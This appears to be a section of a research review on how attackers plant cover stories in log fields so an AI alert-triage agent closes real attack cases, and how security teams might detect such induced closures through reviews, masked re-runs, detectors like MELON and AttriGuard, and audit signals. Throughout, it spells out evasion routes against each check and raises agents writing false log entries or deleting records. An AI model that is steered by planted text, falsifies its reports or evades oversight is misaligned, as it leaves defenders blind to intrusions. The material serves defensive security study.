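Canale found a milder form of the same problem when testing the small triage model on 83 alerts about types of attack that were not in its training data. The model wrongly closed 30 of them. It closed 25 of the 56 alerts about people using emergency access when there was no emergency (45%), compared with 5 of the other 27 (19%).

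The similarities between closures therefore matter. A weakness in the model tends to cause the same kind of wrong closure across many users and machines. Planted text can make the agent close different kinds of alerts, such as those for a login, a new account and a download, that share only an intruder or an excuse. An honest mistake can also produce this pattern. If an outdated staff list still names the contractor as a server administrator, the agent might dismiss all three alerts.

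There is no cluster to find if the attacker needs only one closure. Even when a cluster exists, investigators may not recognise it until they have discovered the intrusion and know which accounts and machines to group together.

### What a random review finds

A security team can check its agent by reinvestigating a random sample of closures. This is much better for finding honest mistakes than induced closures, mainly because honest mistakes are likely to be more common.

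For example, an agent might close 2,000 alerts a week, including 20 attack alerts that it closes by mistake and three that an attacker induces it to close. If reviewers reinvestigate a random 5% of the closures, they have about a 64% chance of drawing at least one of the 20 honest mistakes (1 − 0.95^20), but only about a 14% chance of drawing at least one of the three induced closures (1 − 0.95^3).

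| Share reviewed | Closures to reinvestigate | Chance of drawing at least one of 20 honest mistakes | Chance of drawing at least one of three induced closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 64% | 14% |
| 10% | 200 | 88% | 27% |
| 25% | 500 | over 99% | 58% |
| 54% | 1,080 | almost 100% | 90% |

The team would have to reinvestigate more than half of everything the agent closes to have a 90% chance of drawing at least one of the three. That would undo much of the saving the team bought the agent for.

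Repeating the review every week helps only if the attacker keeps inducing closures. At three induced closures a week, 5% weekly samples would have a 54% chance of including at least one over five weeks. If an attacker needs only three closures, all in the same week, only that week's sample could include them, unless the reviewers also sample older cases.

Reviewers also have to recognise a wrong closure when it appears in their sample. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's explanation missed 46% of wrong closures. At that rate, reviewers' chance of catching one of the three induced closures would fall from 14% to about 8%.

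A reviewer who recognises a wrong closure will probably treat it as an ordinary error, and will usually be right. In the example, only three of the 23 wrong closures are induced, so a randomly drawn one is an honest mistake 87% of the time. Random review is a good way to estimate how often the agent fails, but it can easily miss an attacker who interferes only a few times.

### Hiding the attacker's text

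A masked re-run is a more direct test. The investigator repeats the triage decision with the attacker-writable fields hidden and checks whether the verdict changes. For the finance server login, the investigator gives the same model the same instructions and log entries, but replaces the connecting computer's name with a placeholder. If the agent now escalates the case, the name influenced the verdict, and the investigator flags the closure.

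But a genuine name can affect the agent's decision just as much. Suppose a real backup server connects at night from a new address, and the agent closes the case because it recognises the server's name. With the name hidden, the agent sees an unexplained login at an unusual hour and escalates this case too. The flag shows that the closure depended on text an attacker could have written, but not that an attacker wrote it.

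Masking can also remove the evidence of an attack. If a suspicious command is the only sign of an attack, hiding it may leave the agent with only a known administrator running an unnamed program. The agent then closes the case again, so the re-run raises no flag even if the command contained a cover story. Phishing cases are even harder to test this way because the sender writes the subject, body and links, and hiding them all leaves the agent very little to judge.

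Hiding information does not necessarily make a model more cautious. Flash-lite closed more attacks when Canale withheld background details, although those details came from the company's own records, not from an attacker.

Investigators can reduce some of these problems by replacing the suspicious text with an ordinary value instead of a blank. For example, they could give the connecting computer the name of a typical office laptop. They could also keep the part of a command that shows what it does and remove only the part that explains why. But somebody has to decide which part is which, and program names like the ones Canale's attacker invented combine the two.

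A single re-run can also mislead because models sometimes give different verdicts between runs for no clear reason. In one of Canale's tests, Gemini 4 closed an attack case that it had kept open in an earlier run, although nobody had added any text. Repeating both versions helps guard against this. If the agent closes the case ten times out of ten with the original name and never with a neutral one, the name almost certainly made the difference. If it closes the case six times out of ten with the original name and four with the neutral one, the difference means very little.

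### A few true flags among 200

Induced closures are probably rare, so even a fairly good test will mostly flag other cases. In the example of 2,000 weekly closures, if the masked re-run flags 80% of induced closures and 10% of all others, it will flag on average 2.4 of the three induced closures and about 200 of the other 1,997. Roughly 1.2% of the flagged cases would then be induced closures.

Both percentages are assumptions. No measurement supports the 80%. The 10% resembles the background rate of changed verdicts in Canale's injection test, but those runs added text and hid nothing. A masked re-run removes information that the agent may have needed, so it could easily change more verdicts. The rate could also be lower, because the background rate presumably includes changes in both directions, while a re-run of closed cases can only turn closures into escalations.

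The result depends heavily on this number.

| Other closures flagged | False flags a week | True flags a week | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 2.4 | 11% |
| 10% | 200 | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| 30% | 599 | 2.4 | 0.4% |

For half of its flags to be correct, the re-run could flag only about 0.12% of the other closures, or one in 800. A test that also reacts to honest names and honest explanations seems unlikely to achieve a rate that low.

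The re-run could still be a good way to choose which cases to review. If analysts reinvestigated all of the roughly 200 flagged cases, they would have at least an 80% chance of reinvestigating one of the three induced closures, compared with 27% for 200 cases chosen at random. The 80% figure assumes that the three share one cover story and that the re-run flags either all or none of them. If each had an independent chance of being flagged, the figure would be 99%.

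Canale paid between $0.0008 and $0.009 per model call, so re-running 2,000 decisions once would cost about $2 to $18 at those prices, and more for agents that make many searches. The analysts' time would cost far more, since 200 flagged cases at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours.

### Detectors built for other agents

Researchers have built detectors on similar principles for assistants that carry out a user's requests. An attacker who hijacks such an assistant usually wants it to do something the user did not ask for, such as send money or forward a private file. The owner of a triage agent, however, expects it to close some cases, so an induced closure is harder to recognise.

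*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the masked re-run described above by hiding the user's request and keeping the outside text. The agent works normally, while a second copy receives everything the agent's tools have returned, with only a neutral request to summarise it and follow any instructions it contains. If both attempt nearly the same action, such as sending money to the same account, the action probably came from the outside text, and MELON stops the agent.

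Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 629 attacks on banking, Slack, travel and office assistants. Against the most effective of four fixed kinds of attack, MELON cut the attack success rate with GPT-4o from 51% to about 1%. But the share of users' tasks that the assistant completed during these attacks also fell, from 54% to 33%.

MELON also raised false alarms on nine of the 97 tasks that contained no attack. In all nine, the user had told the assistant to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks, since anyone who can edit the list can control the assistant.

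In triage, MELON would probably catch a direct order to close the case, because the second copy would try to follow it. It would probably miss a cover story, such as a computer name that suggests a backup job. The name contains no instruction, so nothing in it would prompt the copy that only has to summarise the log to close the case. MELON would therefore be most useful against direct orders, which newer models already tend to resist.

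It would also miss false notes and summaries, because it compares only the agents' actions. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON and found that 48 worked through the text of the assistant's reply, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

The word "provable" in the paper's subtitle refers to a version that averages the results of many neutral requests. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper limit on its error rate that shrinks exponentially with the number of requests. With 100 requests and fairly clear differences between harmless and hijacked actions, the limit falls below 0.1%. The derivation requires the individual errors to be independent, which is doubtful when one model reads the same outside text every time.

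Repeating a masked re-run has a similar limit. It averages out random changes in the verdict, but if hiding an honest server name reliably makes the agent escalate, more repetitions will produce the same false flag.

AttriGuard, the detector by He and colleagues, is closer to the masked re-run. Whenever the agent proposes an action, AttriGuard repeats that step with the outside text rewritten to weaken any instructions while keeping the facts. If the agent no longer proposes roughly the same action, AttriGuard blocks it. AttriGuard uses several versions of the text, rewritten to different degrees, because light rewriting may leave an instruction intact and heavy rewriting may destroy information the agent needs.

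In a masked re-run, an agent that searches the logs may choose different searches, find different records and reach a different verdict for that reason alone. AttriGuard avoids this by giving the repeated step the same history of earlier actions and results, so that only the wording of the outside text differs.

None of the fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard in tests with four models and two benchmarks. Agents using AttriGuard consumed about twice as many tokens as unprotected agents and completed about 3% fewer tasks. He et al. then gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence and let it improve its text after each attempt. This is a much harder test than MELON's evaluation, which used four kinds of fixed text. With Gemini 2.5, the attacker succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences that had done well on fixed attacks.

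AttriGuard's good results may not carry over to triage. It weakens instructions but is designed to preserve information, so it does little to a cover story's false claims. If the rewritten log still contains the claim that the computer's name refers to a backup job, the agent will probably close the case again, and AttriGuard will not prevent it.

He et al. also exclude cases in which the user has authorised outside text to fully determine whether the assistant takes the action the attacker wants. Their example is an assistant that must read a web page and email Alice if it is in English and Bob if it is not. AttriGuard should stop a page that makes the assistant email Carol, but an attacker who wants the email to go to Alice can write the page in English. Triage is similar, because the agent's owner has told it to read the evidence and either close or escalate the case. An attacker who makes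 the evidence look harmless gets the case closed, which is one of the two permitted results.

*CausalArmor* (2026) describes a related method that removes one piece of the input at a time and measures how much the model's output changes. If outside text influences the output more than the user's request does, the method treats this as a sign of an attack. This test would work poorly in triage, where the evidence should influence the verdict more than a standing instruction to investigate alerts does. An analyst could still use the measurements to find which log field contributed most to a closure.

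*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model by intervening in its computation and measuring how the scores for competing tools change. This method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a triage agent from a vendor normally does not have.

MELON and AttriGuard were evaluated on general assistant tasks, so their error rates are weak evidence of how well they would work in alert triage. A useful test would need attacks that the agent closes only because of planted text, similar attacks that it closes by honest mistake, and harmless cases whose closure depends on an honest explanation. Without the honest mistakes, a detector could score well just by recognising attacks, and the test would not show whether the detector can tell induced closures from honest mistakes.

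### One closure or several

A masked re-run is more informative once investigators know that a closure was wrong. In the weekly example, they would then need to distinguish the three induced closures from only 20 honest mistakes, instead of from 1,997 other closures. If the re-run still flags 80% of induced closures and 10% of honest mistakes, it would flag an average of 2.4 induced closures and two honest mistakes. A flagged closure would then have about a 55% chance of being induced, up from 13% before the test. If the re-run flagged 30% of honest mistakes, the chance would be 29%.

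The higher figure for honest mistakes may be more realistic. Intruders have long given their programs harmless-sounding names to fool people and older security software. If such a name also misleads a triage agent, the verdict depends on the attacker's text, even though the attacker may never have thought about the agent. Whether this counts as an induced closure is partly a matter of definition, but either way the name will probably mislead the agent again.

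Finding a cover story clearly written for an AI system does not prove that the story caused the closure. Flash-lite closed 19 of Canale's 46 attack cases without any planted text, and the attacker's first try closed about six more. If every case had contained a story from the start, and the stories had not made the model more suspicious of those 19, investigators would have found about 25 closed cases with a planted story, but the story would have caused only about six of the closures. With Gemini 4, it would have caused four of eight.

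A single closure can therefore be classified as probably induced only if the agent read a claim that the attacker could have written and an independent record contradicts that claim, for example because the change ticket it cites does not exist. When the case is rerun several times, the agent must also consistently close it with the claim in place and consistently escalate it when neutral text replaces the claim. Rerunning the case requires a copy of what the agent read and access to the same version of the model. If either is missing, it will often be impossible to tell whether the closure was induced or an honest mistake.

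Several closures can make a stronger case for manipulation than one if each adds independent evidence. Three closures that all depend on the same computer name may be little better than one, because an agent that misreads the name once will probably misread it three times. Three different false explanations for one intruder's actions are much harder to explain as honest mistakes, especially if the agent escalated that intruder's other alerts.

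Once investigators find one false explanation, they can also search the other closed cases for the same ticket number, phrase or naming pattern. A made-up ticket number should appear in very few honest cases, so this search would produce far fewer false flags than a masked re-run of every closed case. It can also find closures that a random sample missed, and each one deserves a new investigation whether or not the text caused the agent's mistake.

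## Which audit records expose an induced closure

An investigator who wants to rerun a closed case needs a copy of what the agent read. Microsoft's case systems keep a detailed history of changes to a case, but Microsoft documents much less about the input the model received for its verdict. A company that wants to detect induced closures may therefore have to collect some records itself, and it has to start before an attack.

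### Seven records for each closure

The table shows how seven records apply to the finance server login, where the agent accepted a computer name that suggested backup work. The last column covers Defender and SecurityIncident, the Sentinel table that stores case history.

| Record | What it would show about the login | What Microsoft documents |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new value of each field | The status went from new to resolved, and the severity stayed high | Sentinel stores the state of the case after every change, so the previous entry holds the old value |
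| Identity behind the change | The agent closed the case, not an analyst | Sentinel names the source of each change, and Defender logs changes by users and by the system |
| Time of the change | The closure came four minutes after the login | Sentinel stores it with each entry |
| Exact text the model read | Whether the model saw the unfamiliar address as well as the computer's name | SecurityIncident has no column for it |
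| Searches and their results | The agent searched for the address but never opened the ticket system | Defender shows the steps the agent took |
| Evidence cited for the verdict | The agent relied on the computer's name | The agent's explanation in Defender includes the evidence it used |
| Versions of the model and its instructions | Which software a re-run has to use | SecurityIncident has no column for them |

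The exact text given to the model matters because the model may not have seen everything in the case. In Canale's main triage test, 65 alerts contained evidence of an attack, but the software passed the model only the last 25 events behind each alert. For six of the 65 alerts, none of those events belonged to the attack. Someone who later read one of those six alerts in full would wonder how the model had overlooked an attack it was never shown.

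Keeping the text of log entries is better than listing only their numbers, because the raw logs may expire before anyone investigates. Storage is a minor obstacle. Complete records of a week's 2,000 closures would take up 40 to 270 megabytes, based on the token counts that Tsegai and colleagues measured and roughly four characters per token. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the copies would include employees' emails and any passwords that someone typed into a command line.

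ALERT-BENCH is a good model for recording searches. Its transcripts keep every query with its settings and results, and they distinguish a search that found nothing from one that the server rejected. A rejected query provides no information about the alert, but a poorly designed log could make it look like an empty result. Tsegai and colleagues wrote two separate programs to read the transcripts, and the programs agreed in all 6,235 investigations on whether the agent had found any records.

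The model's stated confidence is much less useful. Canale's fine-tuned models gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer because every training example used that number. Confidence varied for Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, but their Brier scores, which measure the error in stated probabilities, were 0.25 and 0.18. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always gave 50% confidence would score 0.25. A team that reviewed only low-confidence closures could miss many wrong ones.

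### Telling the agent's changes from a person's

Microsoft calls SecurityIncident an audit table because it stores the history of each case instead of the case itself. According to Microsoft's *Manage your SOC better with incident metrics*, every new case or update adds an entry. If an agent lowers a case's severity from high to low, one entry contains "high" and the next contains "low". No column records the change itself, so an investigator has to compare the two entries.

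Defender's activity log records changes by users and the system, and analysts can filter out comments. An investigator should work from the log rather than an exported PDF of the case. The PDF includes the logged activities, but Microsoft limits it to 100 pieces of evidence and ten assets of each type.

The account a customer gives an agent determines whether these histories distinguish the agent from a person. An Agent ID identifies the agent separately, but if the agent shares a user account with an employee, the log shows the same name for both. Microsoft recommends a dedicated account with a recognisable name.

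The same problem can arise with Sentinel's playbooks, which do the work of a SOAR platform. According to Microsoft, a playbook can update a case under a software identity or a user's account. If an analyst connected the playbook with her own account, its closures may appear under her name. A log can also list something other than an account as the source of a change. In the forum question about closed cases that kept reopening, an entry listed an updated alert as the cause.

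A log that names only the analyst who approved a closure can also hide the fact that an agent proposed it. The log should name both, because the attacker's text may have influenced the proposal and the analyst may only have glanced at it.

Microsoft does not say whether the decision tree in Defender or the Purview audit logs include the full text that its triage agent received. A customer could find out by reporting a harmless test email that contains an unusual phrase, then searching the logs for that phrase. The analysts who check the agent also need access to the data it used, and Microsoft tells customers to give them at least the agent's permissions.

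Companies can attach a list of tasks to a case in Sentinel, and Microsoft provides a query that finds closed cases with unfinished tasks. If the list for an unusual login included "confirm the change ticket", the query would find any case that the agent closed without marking this task complete. It would also find cases in which an analyst did the work but forgot to mark it complete.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

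If an agent has write access to the audit log, text that causes it to close a case might also cause it to delete the record of a search that contradicted the verdict. The agent's account should therefore have no permission to edit or delete log entries, or to shorten their retention period.

Sentinel adds new entries instead of replacing old ones, which helps preserve a case's history. When somebody deletes a task from the case, the task appears once more with the status "Deleted" and then disappears from later entries, but the earlier ones still contain it. This works only as long as the agent cannot alter the table.

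A log that nobody can edit may still contain false entries if the model writes them. A manipulated model could add "checked the change ticket, approved" without opening the ticket system. The software that runs the searches has to record them instead. In AIDA, for example, a component without a language model performs each search and logs the result.

The log will also contain the attacker's text. If the company asks a second language model to review the closures, the same cover story may mislead it too. Fixed database queries do not have this weakness and can perform most of the checks below.

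### Looking up the ticket

A company can check a claimed approval by taking every ticket number from the resolution note and the text the model read, then looking each one up in the system that issues those tickets. The query should flag a closure if a ticket does not exist or covers a different machine, account or time. This check catches invented tickets and real ones that an intruder has copied from elsewhere.

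Canale lists six cover stories that led a model to close an attack case. Three cite a ticket number, and a fourth claims that somebody notified the on-call security team in Slack. The company could check all four of these claims. The other two stories only make the activity look like the work of a routine program. They contain no claim of approval to look up, so an attacker can use this approach to avoid the check.

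Legitimate work sometimes fails the check as well. An engineer may mistype the ticket number, cite a supplier's ticket, or repair an outage before opening a ticket. A genuine approval does not prove that work is legitimate either, since in one of Canale's simulated attacks an insider obtains the required approval from colleagues within seconds.

Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving triage agents access to change records. Neither they nor Canale tested this, so no one has measured how many induced closures a ticket lookup would find.

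### Comparing the note with the logs

A reviewer can find a false closure note by checking each factual statement in it against the raw logs and the record of the agent's searches. This catches claims of checks the agent never made, and it can also catch a note that reports no other activity from an address when the logs contain some.

Late data can produce the same contradiction without any manipulation. In one of Canale's tests, laptops stayed offline for hours before sending their logs, and 2% of events never arrived. A note written at 2:14 may have been correct on the evidence available then, so the log should record both when an event happened and when it reached the SIEM. Unmanipulated agents also make mistakes when they summarize their findings.

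Checking only whether the cited events exist would probably find very little. In Canale's study, even for the small model without triage training, only 0.02% of citations were to events that didn't exist. Comparing the agent's claims with the log's contents also misses the attack if the agent accurately repeats a false claim in the log.

### Evidence that only the attacker wrote

A benign verdict is suspect when all the evidence for it comes from fields an attacker can write to. To find such verdicts, the company has to know who controls each field. Pandey and Bhujang list the user agent, requested web address, payload, DNS query, attempted username and raw log message as attacker-writable. They recommend tracking where each field came from and requiring the model to cite the specific fields that support a benign verdict.

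Canale's models cited whole events, which is too coarse for detecting induced closures. The login event contains the time and source address, which the server recorded, as well as the computer name that the intruder chose. If the model cites only the event, a query cannot show which of these fields influenced its decision.

This signal would catch most cover stories if the model cited its evidence faithfully, but it would also flag many correct closures, such as those of genuine invoice emails. It is also easy to defeat, perhaps by accident. If the model also cites one neutral fact that the server recorded, such as the successful login, the evidence no longer comes only from the attacker. A masked re-run doesn't rely on the model's own account of its evidence, but it has the drawbacks described earlier.

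### Closing after empty searches

The query for this signal flags every closure in which none of the agent's searches returned a record. This is the only one of the eight signals with a measured error rate, but the measurement covers honest mistakes rather than induced closures.

In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of dismissals were wrong when the agent had found no records, compared with about 9% when it had found at least one. Flagging every dismissal made without records would have caught only 35% of the wrong ones.

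The signal would perform worse in a queue with fewer attacks. In the earlier example of 2,000 weekly closures, 23 are wrong. At the rates from ALERT-BENCH, the signal would flag about eight of those 23 and roughly 370 of the correct closures, so only about 2% of its flags would be right. This estimate also assumes that induced closures follow empty searches as often as honest mistakes do, which nobody has tested.

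Flagging every closure with at least one empty search would help little with a more thorough agent. AIDA averaged 1.17 empty searches per alert, but only ten of its 225 attack investigations included one, so nearly all of its empty searches came from harmless alerts. The stricter query would also have failed on AIDA, because AIDA found at least one record for every attack alert, including the seven it missed.

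Rerunning the empty searches a day later takes little effort and may find logs that arrived late. An attacker can avoid the flag by leaving something harmless for the agent to find, such as a visit to the company's public website from the address later used in the attack.

### Unexplained severity cuts

A query can compare consecutive SecurityIncident entries and flag any incident whose severity fell while its list of alerts stayed the same. The agent may have found new evidence that it did not add to the incident, so the query should also check the search record for results that arrived before the downgrade.

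Companies with an incomplete history can run a simpler check by comparing a Defender case's severity with that of its most serious alert. If the case ranks lower, a person or program has probably changed its severity. A query can make this comparison because Sentinel, according to Microsoft, keeps alerts from all sources in a separate table called SecurityAlert.

Both checks can find attacks whose cases were downgraded but are still open. They will also flag a downgrade by an analyst who knows that the affected machine is a test server. An attacker could defeat the comparison of entries by triggering a trivial alert just before the agent decides, so that the case appears to contain new evidence. This would not affect the simpler check, because the most serious alert would still have a higher severity than the case.

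### Merges with nothing in common

For each merge, the company can list the accounts and machines in each original case and flag the merge if the lists do not overlap. The older SecurityIncident entries should still show which alerts belonged to which case. This check could catch an agent that moved an attack into an unrelated newsletter case.

Some correct merges will fail this test because the two cases are linked by a shared file or email sender. Others will fail because one case names a person's account and the other names the same person's laptop. Canale found that when detection software had no inventory of who owned which device, it treated a person and their device as unrelated, and false alarms rose from 31 to 51 a day. A merge check would need the same inventory.

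An attacker may be able to create an overlap. The intruder on the finance server chose the connecting computer's name, so they could have copied the name of a machine from a harmless case. The query should therefore match machines by an identifier the company assigned, such as a device certificate.

### Near-identical alerts

An attacker's retries can show up as alerts that share a detection rule, a target and an action. Tsegai and colleagues compared log lines after hiding the time and process number, which change with every event. A query for retries would also have to hide the text that an attacker can vary. It should then flag groups in which the agent escalated some alerts and closed others, especially if the explanation changed in between.

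Repeated logins alone are weak evidence of malicious activity. Successful mail logins accounted for 433 of the 1,022 harmless alerts in ALERT-BENCH. In one harmless case, an account logged in seven times in three minutes from the same internal address, which is consistent with a mail program reconnecting.

In Canale's test of an attacker who retries, many of the induced closures came on the first try, so even a perfect query for this signal would have caught none of the induced closures with Gemini 4 and at most about nine of the roughly 15 with flash-lite. An attacker who practises on another system leaves no group of attempts to find.

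### New alerts after the closure

After an agent closes a case, a query can check for new alerts about the same account, machine or address and send the old case to an analyst if it finds one. A month would be a reasonable initial period. This catches an intruder who continues the attack after the closure, whatever text persuaded the agent. The SecurityAlert table makes the search fairly simple, but some products leave fields empty, and an alert without an account name can't be matched by account.

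Intruders often move from one account or machine to another, so the query should follow known links between them. Allowing ten false alarms a day, Canale's detection software found 81% of the attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems when it passed suspicion along such links, and 62% when it didn't. These figures cover only the detection of new attacks, but the same links should also help in reviewing closed cases.

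Canale's software did not pass suspicion through anything with more than 150 connections, because following every link would connect half the company through a few shared servers. Busy accounts will still cause false flags, for example when an on-call engineer uses emergency access during two outages in the same week.

An attacker can evade this signal by waiting until the month is over or by switching to an account with no known link to the first. The signal also comes late, because it appears only after the intruder acts again.

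### The signals on the finance server login

At 2:14 on Saturday, the company could already have looked up the ticket number in the computer's name and found no match, because the intruder had invented it. The empty-search query would also have flagged the case, since the agent found no other activity from the address.

The agent's only positive evidence for a benign verdict was the computer's name, but it also relied on a search that returned no results. If the check for attacker-writable evidence counts that empty search as evidence from the company's own logs, it does not flag the case.

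The note describes the login as "approved backup work", and nothing in the login record contradicts this. A reviewer would find the contradiction only in the backup software's log, which lists no job at that time.

On Sunday night, the payroll alert lists the same server, so the query for new alerts sends the Saturday case to an analyst, but the intruder has already copied the files by then.

The table ranks the eight signals by how little an attacker can change the result by writing different text.

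| Signal | What different text can do | Login case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New alert after the closure | Nothing, though the intruder can switch accounts | Flagged on Sunday night | Expected |
| Severity cut without new evidence | Nothing once the agent has lowered the severity | Flagged only if the agent lowers the severity instead of closing the case | Expected |
| Merge with nothing in common | Create a false link through a copied name | Not flagged, because there was no merge | Expected |
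| Closure after empty searches | Influence what the agent searches for | Flagged on Saturday | Measured on honest mistakes |
| Ticket missing from its source | Leave out the ticket number | Flagged on Saturday | Expected |
| Near-identical alerts | Make retries harder to group | Not flagged, because there was one login | Expected, with a ceiling from Canale's test |
| Note contradicts the logs | Supply a false claim that the agent repeats accurately | Flagged only with the backup software's log | Expected |
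| Only attacker-writable evidence | Lead the model to cite a neutral fact as well | Flagged if empty searches do not count as evidence | Expected |

A security team with little time should start with the ticket lookup, even though it ranks fifth. The attacker chooses whether to mention a ticket but does not control what the ticket system returns. A missing ticket is also much more specific evidence than an empty search, because it gives the analyst a false claim to look for in other closed cases.

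The team should not simply add up the signals that flag a case. In the login case, the missing ticket and the attacker-writable evidence both come from the same computer name, so together they are weaker than two independent contradictions. The missing ticket shows that the explanation for the earlier login was false. Sunday's payroll alert, which does not depend on that name, shows that somebody was misusing the server.

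## Rules and reviews that limit what an agent can close

A company can limit false closures by fixing in advance which alerts its agent may close, or by having people check the agent's decisions. In Canale's simulations, fixed rules kept some attacks from being missed but added a few more false alarms a day. Human approval protects less than one might expect, because analysts often accept the wrong "safe" verdicts they are shown.

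### A closing policy

A closing policy is a set of fixed rules outside the model that determine which alerts the model may close. Under Canale's policy, an alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more goes to an analyst without a model call. The model may close any other alert only if its verdict is "benign" and its self-reported confidence in that verdict is at least 0.9.

The detection software calculates the risk score before the model reads anything. It gives each suspicious signal about a person or machine a weight w between 0 and 1, and updates the risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). Signals from rules that fire often get lower weights. In the version Canale recommends, a signal with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.82 if its rule fires once a day and 0.15 if the rule fires 50 times a day.

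In the finance server example, suppose the unfamiliar address has a weight of 0.6 and the unusual hour has a weight of 0.5. Together they give a risk of 0.8 (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). This is above the software's alert threshold of 0.7, so it raises an alert, but the agent may still close it. If the intruder then creates an administrator account and that signal has a weight of 0.5, the risk reaches 0.9. An analyst now gets the alert, regardless of what the intruder has named the connecting computer.

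A cover story aimed at the model does not lower this score, but an intruder can lower it by waiting, because Canale's software halves the risk every six hours. If the intruder waits six hours before creating the account, the login's 0.8 shrinks to 0.4 and the new total is only 0.7. A longer half-life makes waiting less effective but produces more false alarms. When Canale raised the half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

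Canale first added the policy to the simple setup described earlier, in which Gemini 3.1 flash-lite triaged every alert. Of the 39 detected attacks, the number lost fell from 17 to 11, while false alarms rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. At 15 minutes per alert, the extra false alarms would take an analyst a little over an hour a day.

The policy also made the adaptive attacker less successful. With flash-lite, the attacker closed 30% of the remaining cases within eight tries, down from 56%. Against Gemini 4, success within four tries fell from 17% to 8%. However, an attacker can still find alerts below the risk limit and an explanation that the model accepts with enough confidence.

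### The same policy in a complete pipeline

Canale then built a pipeline around the policy. It sent rare, severe signals straight to analysts. For all other signals, it passed risk along the links between accounts, machines and services, so one attack often raised alerts in several places.

Over three simulated two-day periods, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and the other 25 depended on it. With Gemini 4 making those decisions, all 25 reached analysts, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

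The policy only partly explains why the 102 attacks reached analysts. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. When Canale removed the policy's limits on closing, the pipeline lost only about four more attacks and raised 2.5 fewer false alarms a day, so most of the 102 attacks would have reached analysts without those limits. Changing the detection stage made a much larger difference in one of the simulated periods. Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks when it received alerts from the simpler detection software and 67% with the better software, at the same number of false alarms.

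Still, the 102 attacks matter for security beyond what the four show. The model did not decide how those attacks were handled, so no text could have made it hide them. An average measured without an attacker barely reflects that guarantee.

Losing none of 25 attacks also doesn't show that the true loss rate is near zero, because a rate of 11% would still produce that result about one time in 20. When Canale ran the finished pipeline on three new simulated periods, the model lost four attacks. The pipeline kept 57% of all attacks, compared with 61% before.

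The test with an attacker was even smaller, with only seven targeted attacks. Each kept at least one alert open, even though the attacker had four rounds of feedback. With so few targets, the result cannot rule out an attacker success rate of about a third. It also depends on the attack leaving traces in several places. A single login with a stolen password might leave no other alert open if the first were closed.

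Rules about closing alerts don't help when an attack never raises one. The pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types Canale had in mind when tuning its rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of the types written afterwards. The model caused none of the misses, so the detection rules account for the whole gap. A company that worked only on supervising the agent would leave the larger weakness, its detection rules, unfixed.

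Canale's analysts would have had about 91 bundles of related alerts to open each day, of which 4.7 contained no attack. False alarms were this rare because the simulated company suffers dozens of attacks a day. In an ordinary company, nearly all of the queue would be false alarms.

### A model that always says 0.9

The confidence rule works only if the model's confidence score varies with the evidence. Canale's small triage model always output 0.9. The policy requires "0.9 or more", so every benign verdict met the requirement. Raising the minimum to 0.91 would have stopped the model from closing anything.

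The table shows what happened to the 25 attacks whose fate depended on the model.

| Model at the end of the pipeline | False alarms per day | Lost attacks (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 11.1 | 1 |
| Small model, one round of training on labelled alerts | 2.2 | 15 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 7.5 | 4 |
| Small model, two rounds of training on labelled alerts | 10.2 | 0 |

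The model with one round of training had the shortest queue and missed the most attacks. Its confidence was always 0.9, so only the risk rule still limited what it could close. The version with two rounds missed none, but its confidence was also always 0.9, so its better result came from its verdicts, not the confidence rule.

Canale suggests calculating confidence outside the model's text, for example from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, adjusted using alerts with known answers. Nobody has tested this in the pipeline. It would keep the confidence value from being constant, but a convincing cover story could raise a calculated confidence just as it raises a stated one. The risk score is the more robust of the two limits because the attacker's explanations don't affect it.

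### AIDA's challenger and judge

Another approach requires the agent to investigate more thoroughly before closing anything. Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after finding that ordinary agents investigated no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it.

AIDA divides the work among four components. The Strategist, a language model, decides what to search for and then commits to a proposed verdict with supporting evidence. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches. The Adversary, a second role played by a language model, receives the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning, and looks for contradictions or missing information. The Judge then decides the case or sends it back for another round of searches. AIDA allows up to three rounds, with up to five searches in each.

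All four work from a shared ledger of evidence, proposals and challenges. They can add entries but never overwrite them, so a later reader can see what the Strategist claimed before anyone challenged it.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs positive evidence that the activity is harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. A search that returns no results counts as an open question. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

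On ALERT-BENCH, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best of the five ordinary methods. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18% that came from the attack, and only about 12 of the 230 escalated alerts were false alarms. AIDA cost about $109 per 1,000 alerts, compared with $16 for the cheapest method.

The Challenger and the Judge probably contributed little to the increase in attacks caught. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time changing a wrong escalation to a correct dismissal. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist had proposed to dismiss. It also never requested a second round of searches when AIDA ran on GPT-4.1.

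A test of the separate roles supports the same conclusion. On 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack, the Strategist alone missed four attack alerts, as many as the full design, and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The extra roles cut false alarms from five to one. The lower miss rate therefore seems to come from how the Strategist gathers and weighs evidence, and a company that mainly wants to avoid missing attacks might get most of the benefit from the Strategist alone.

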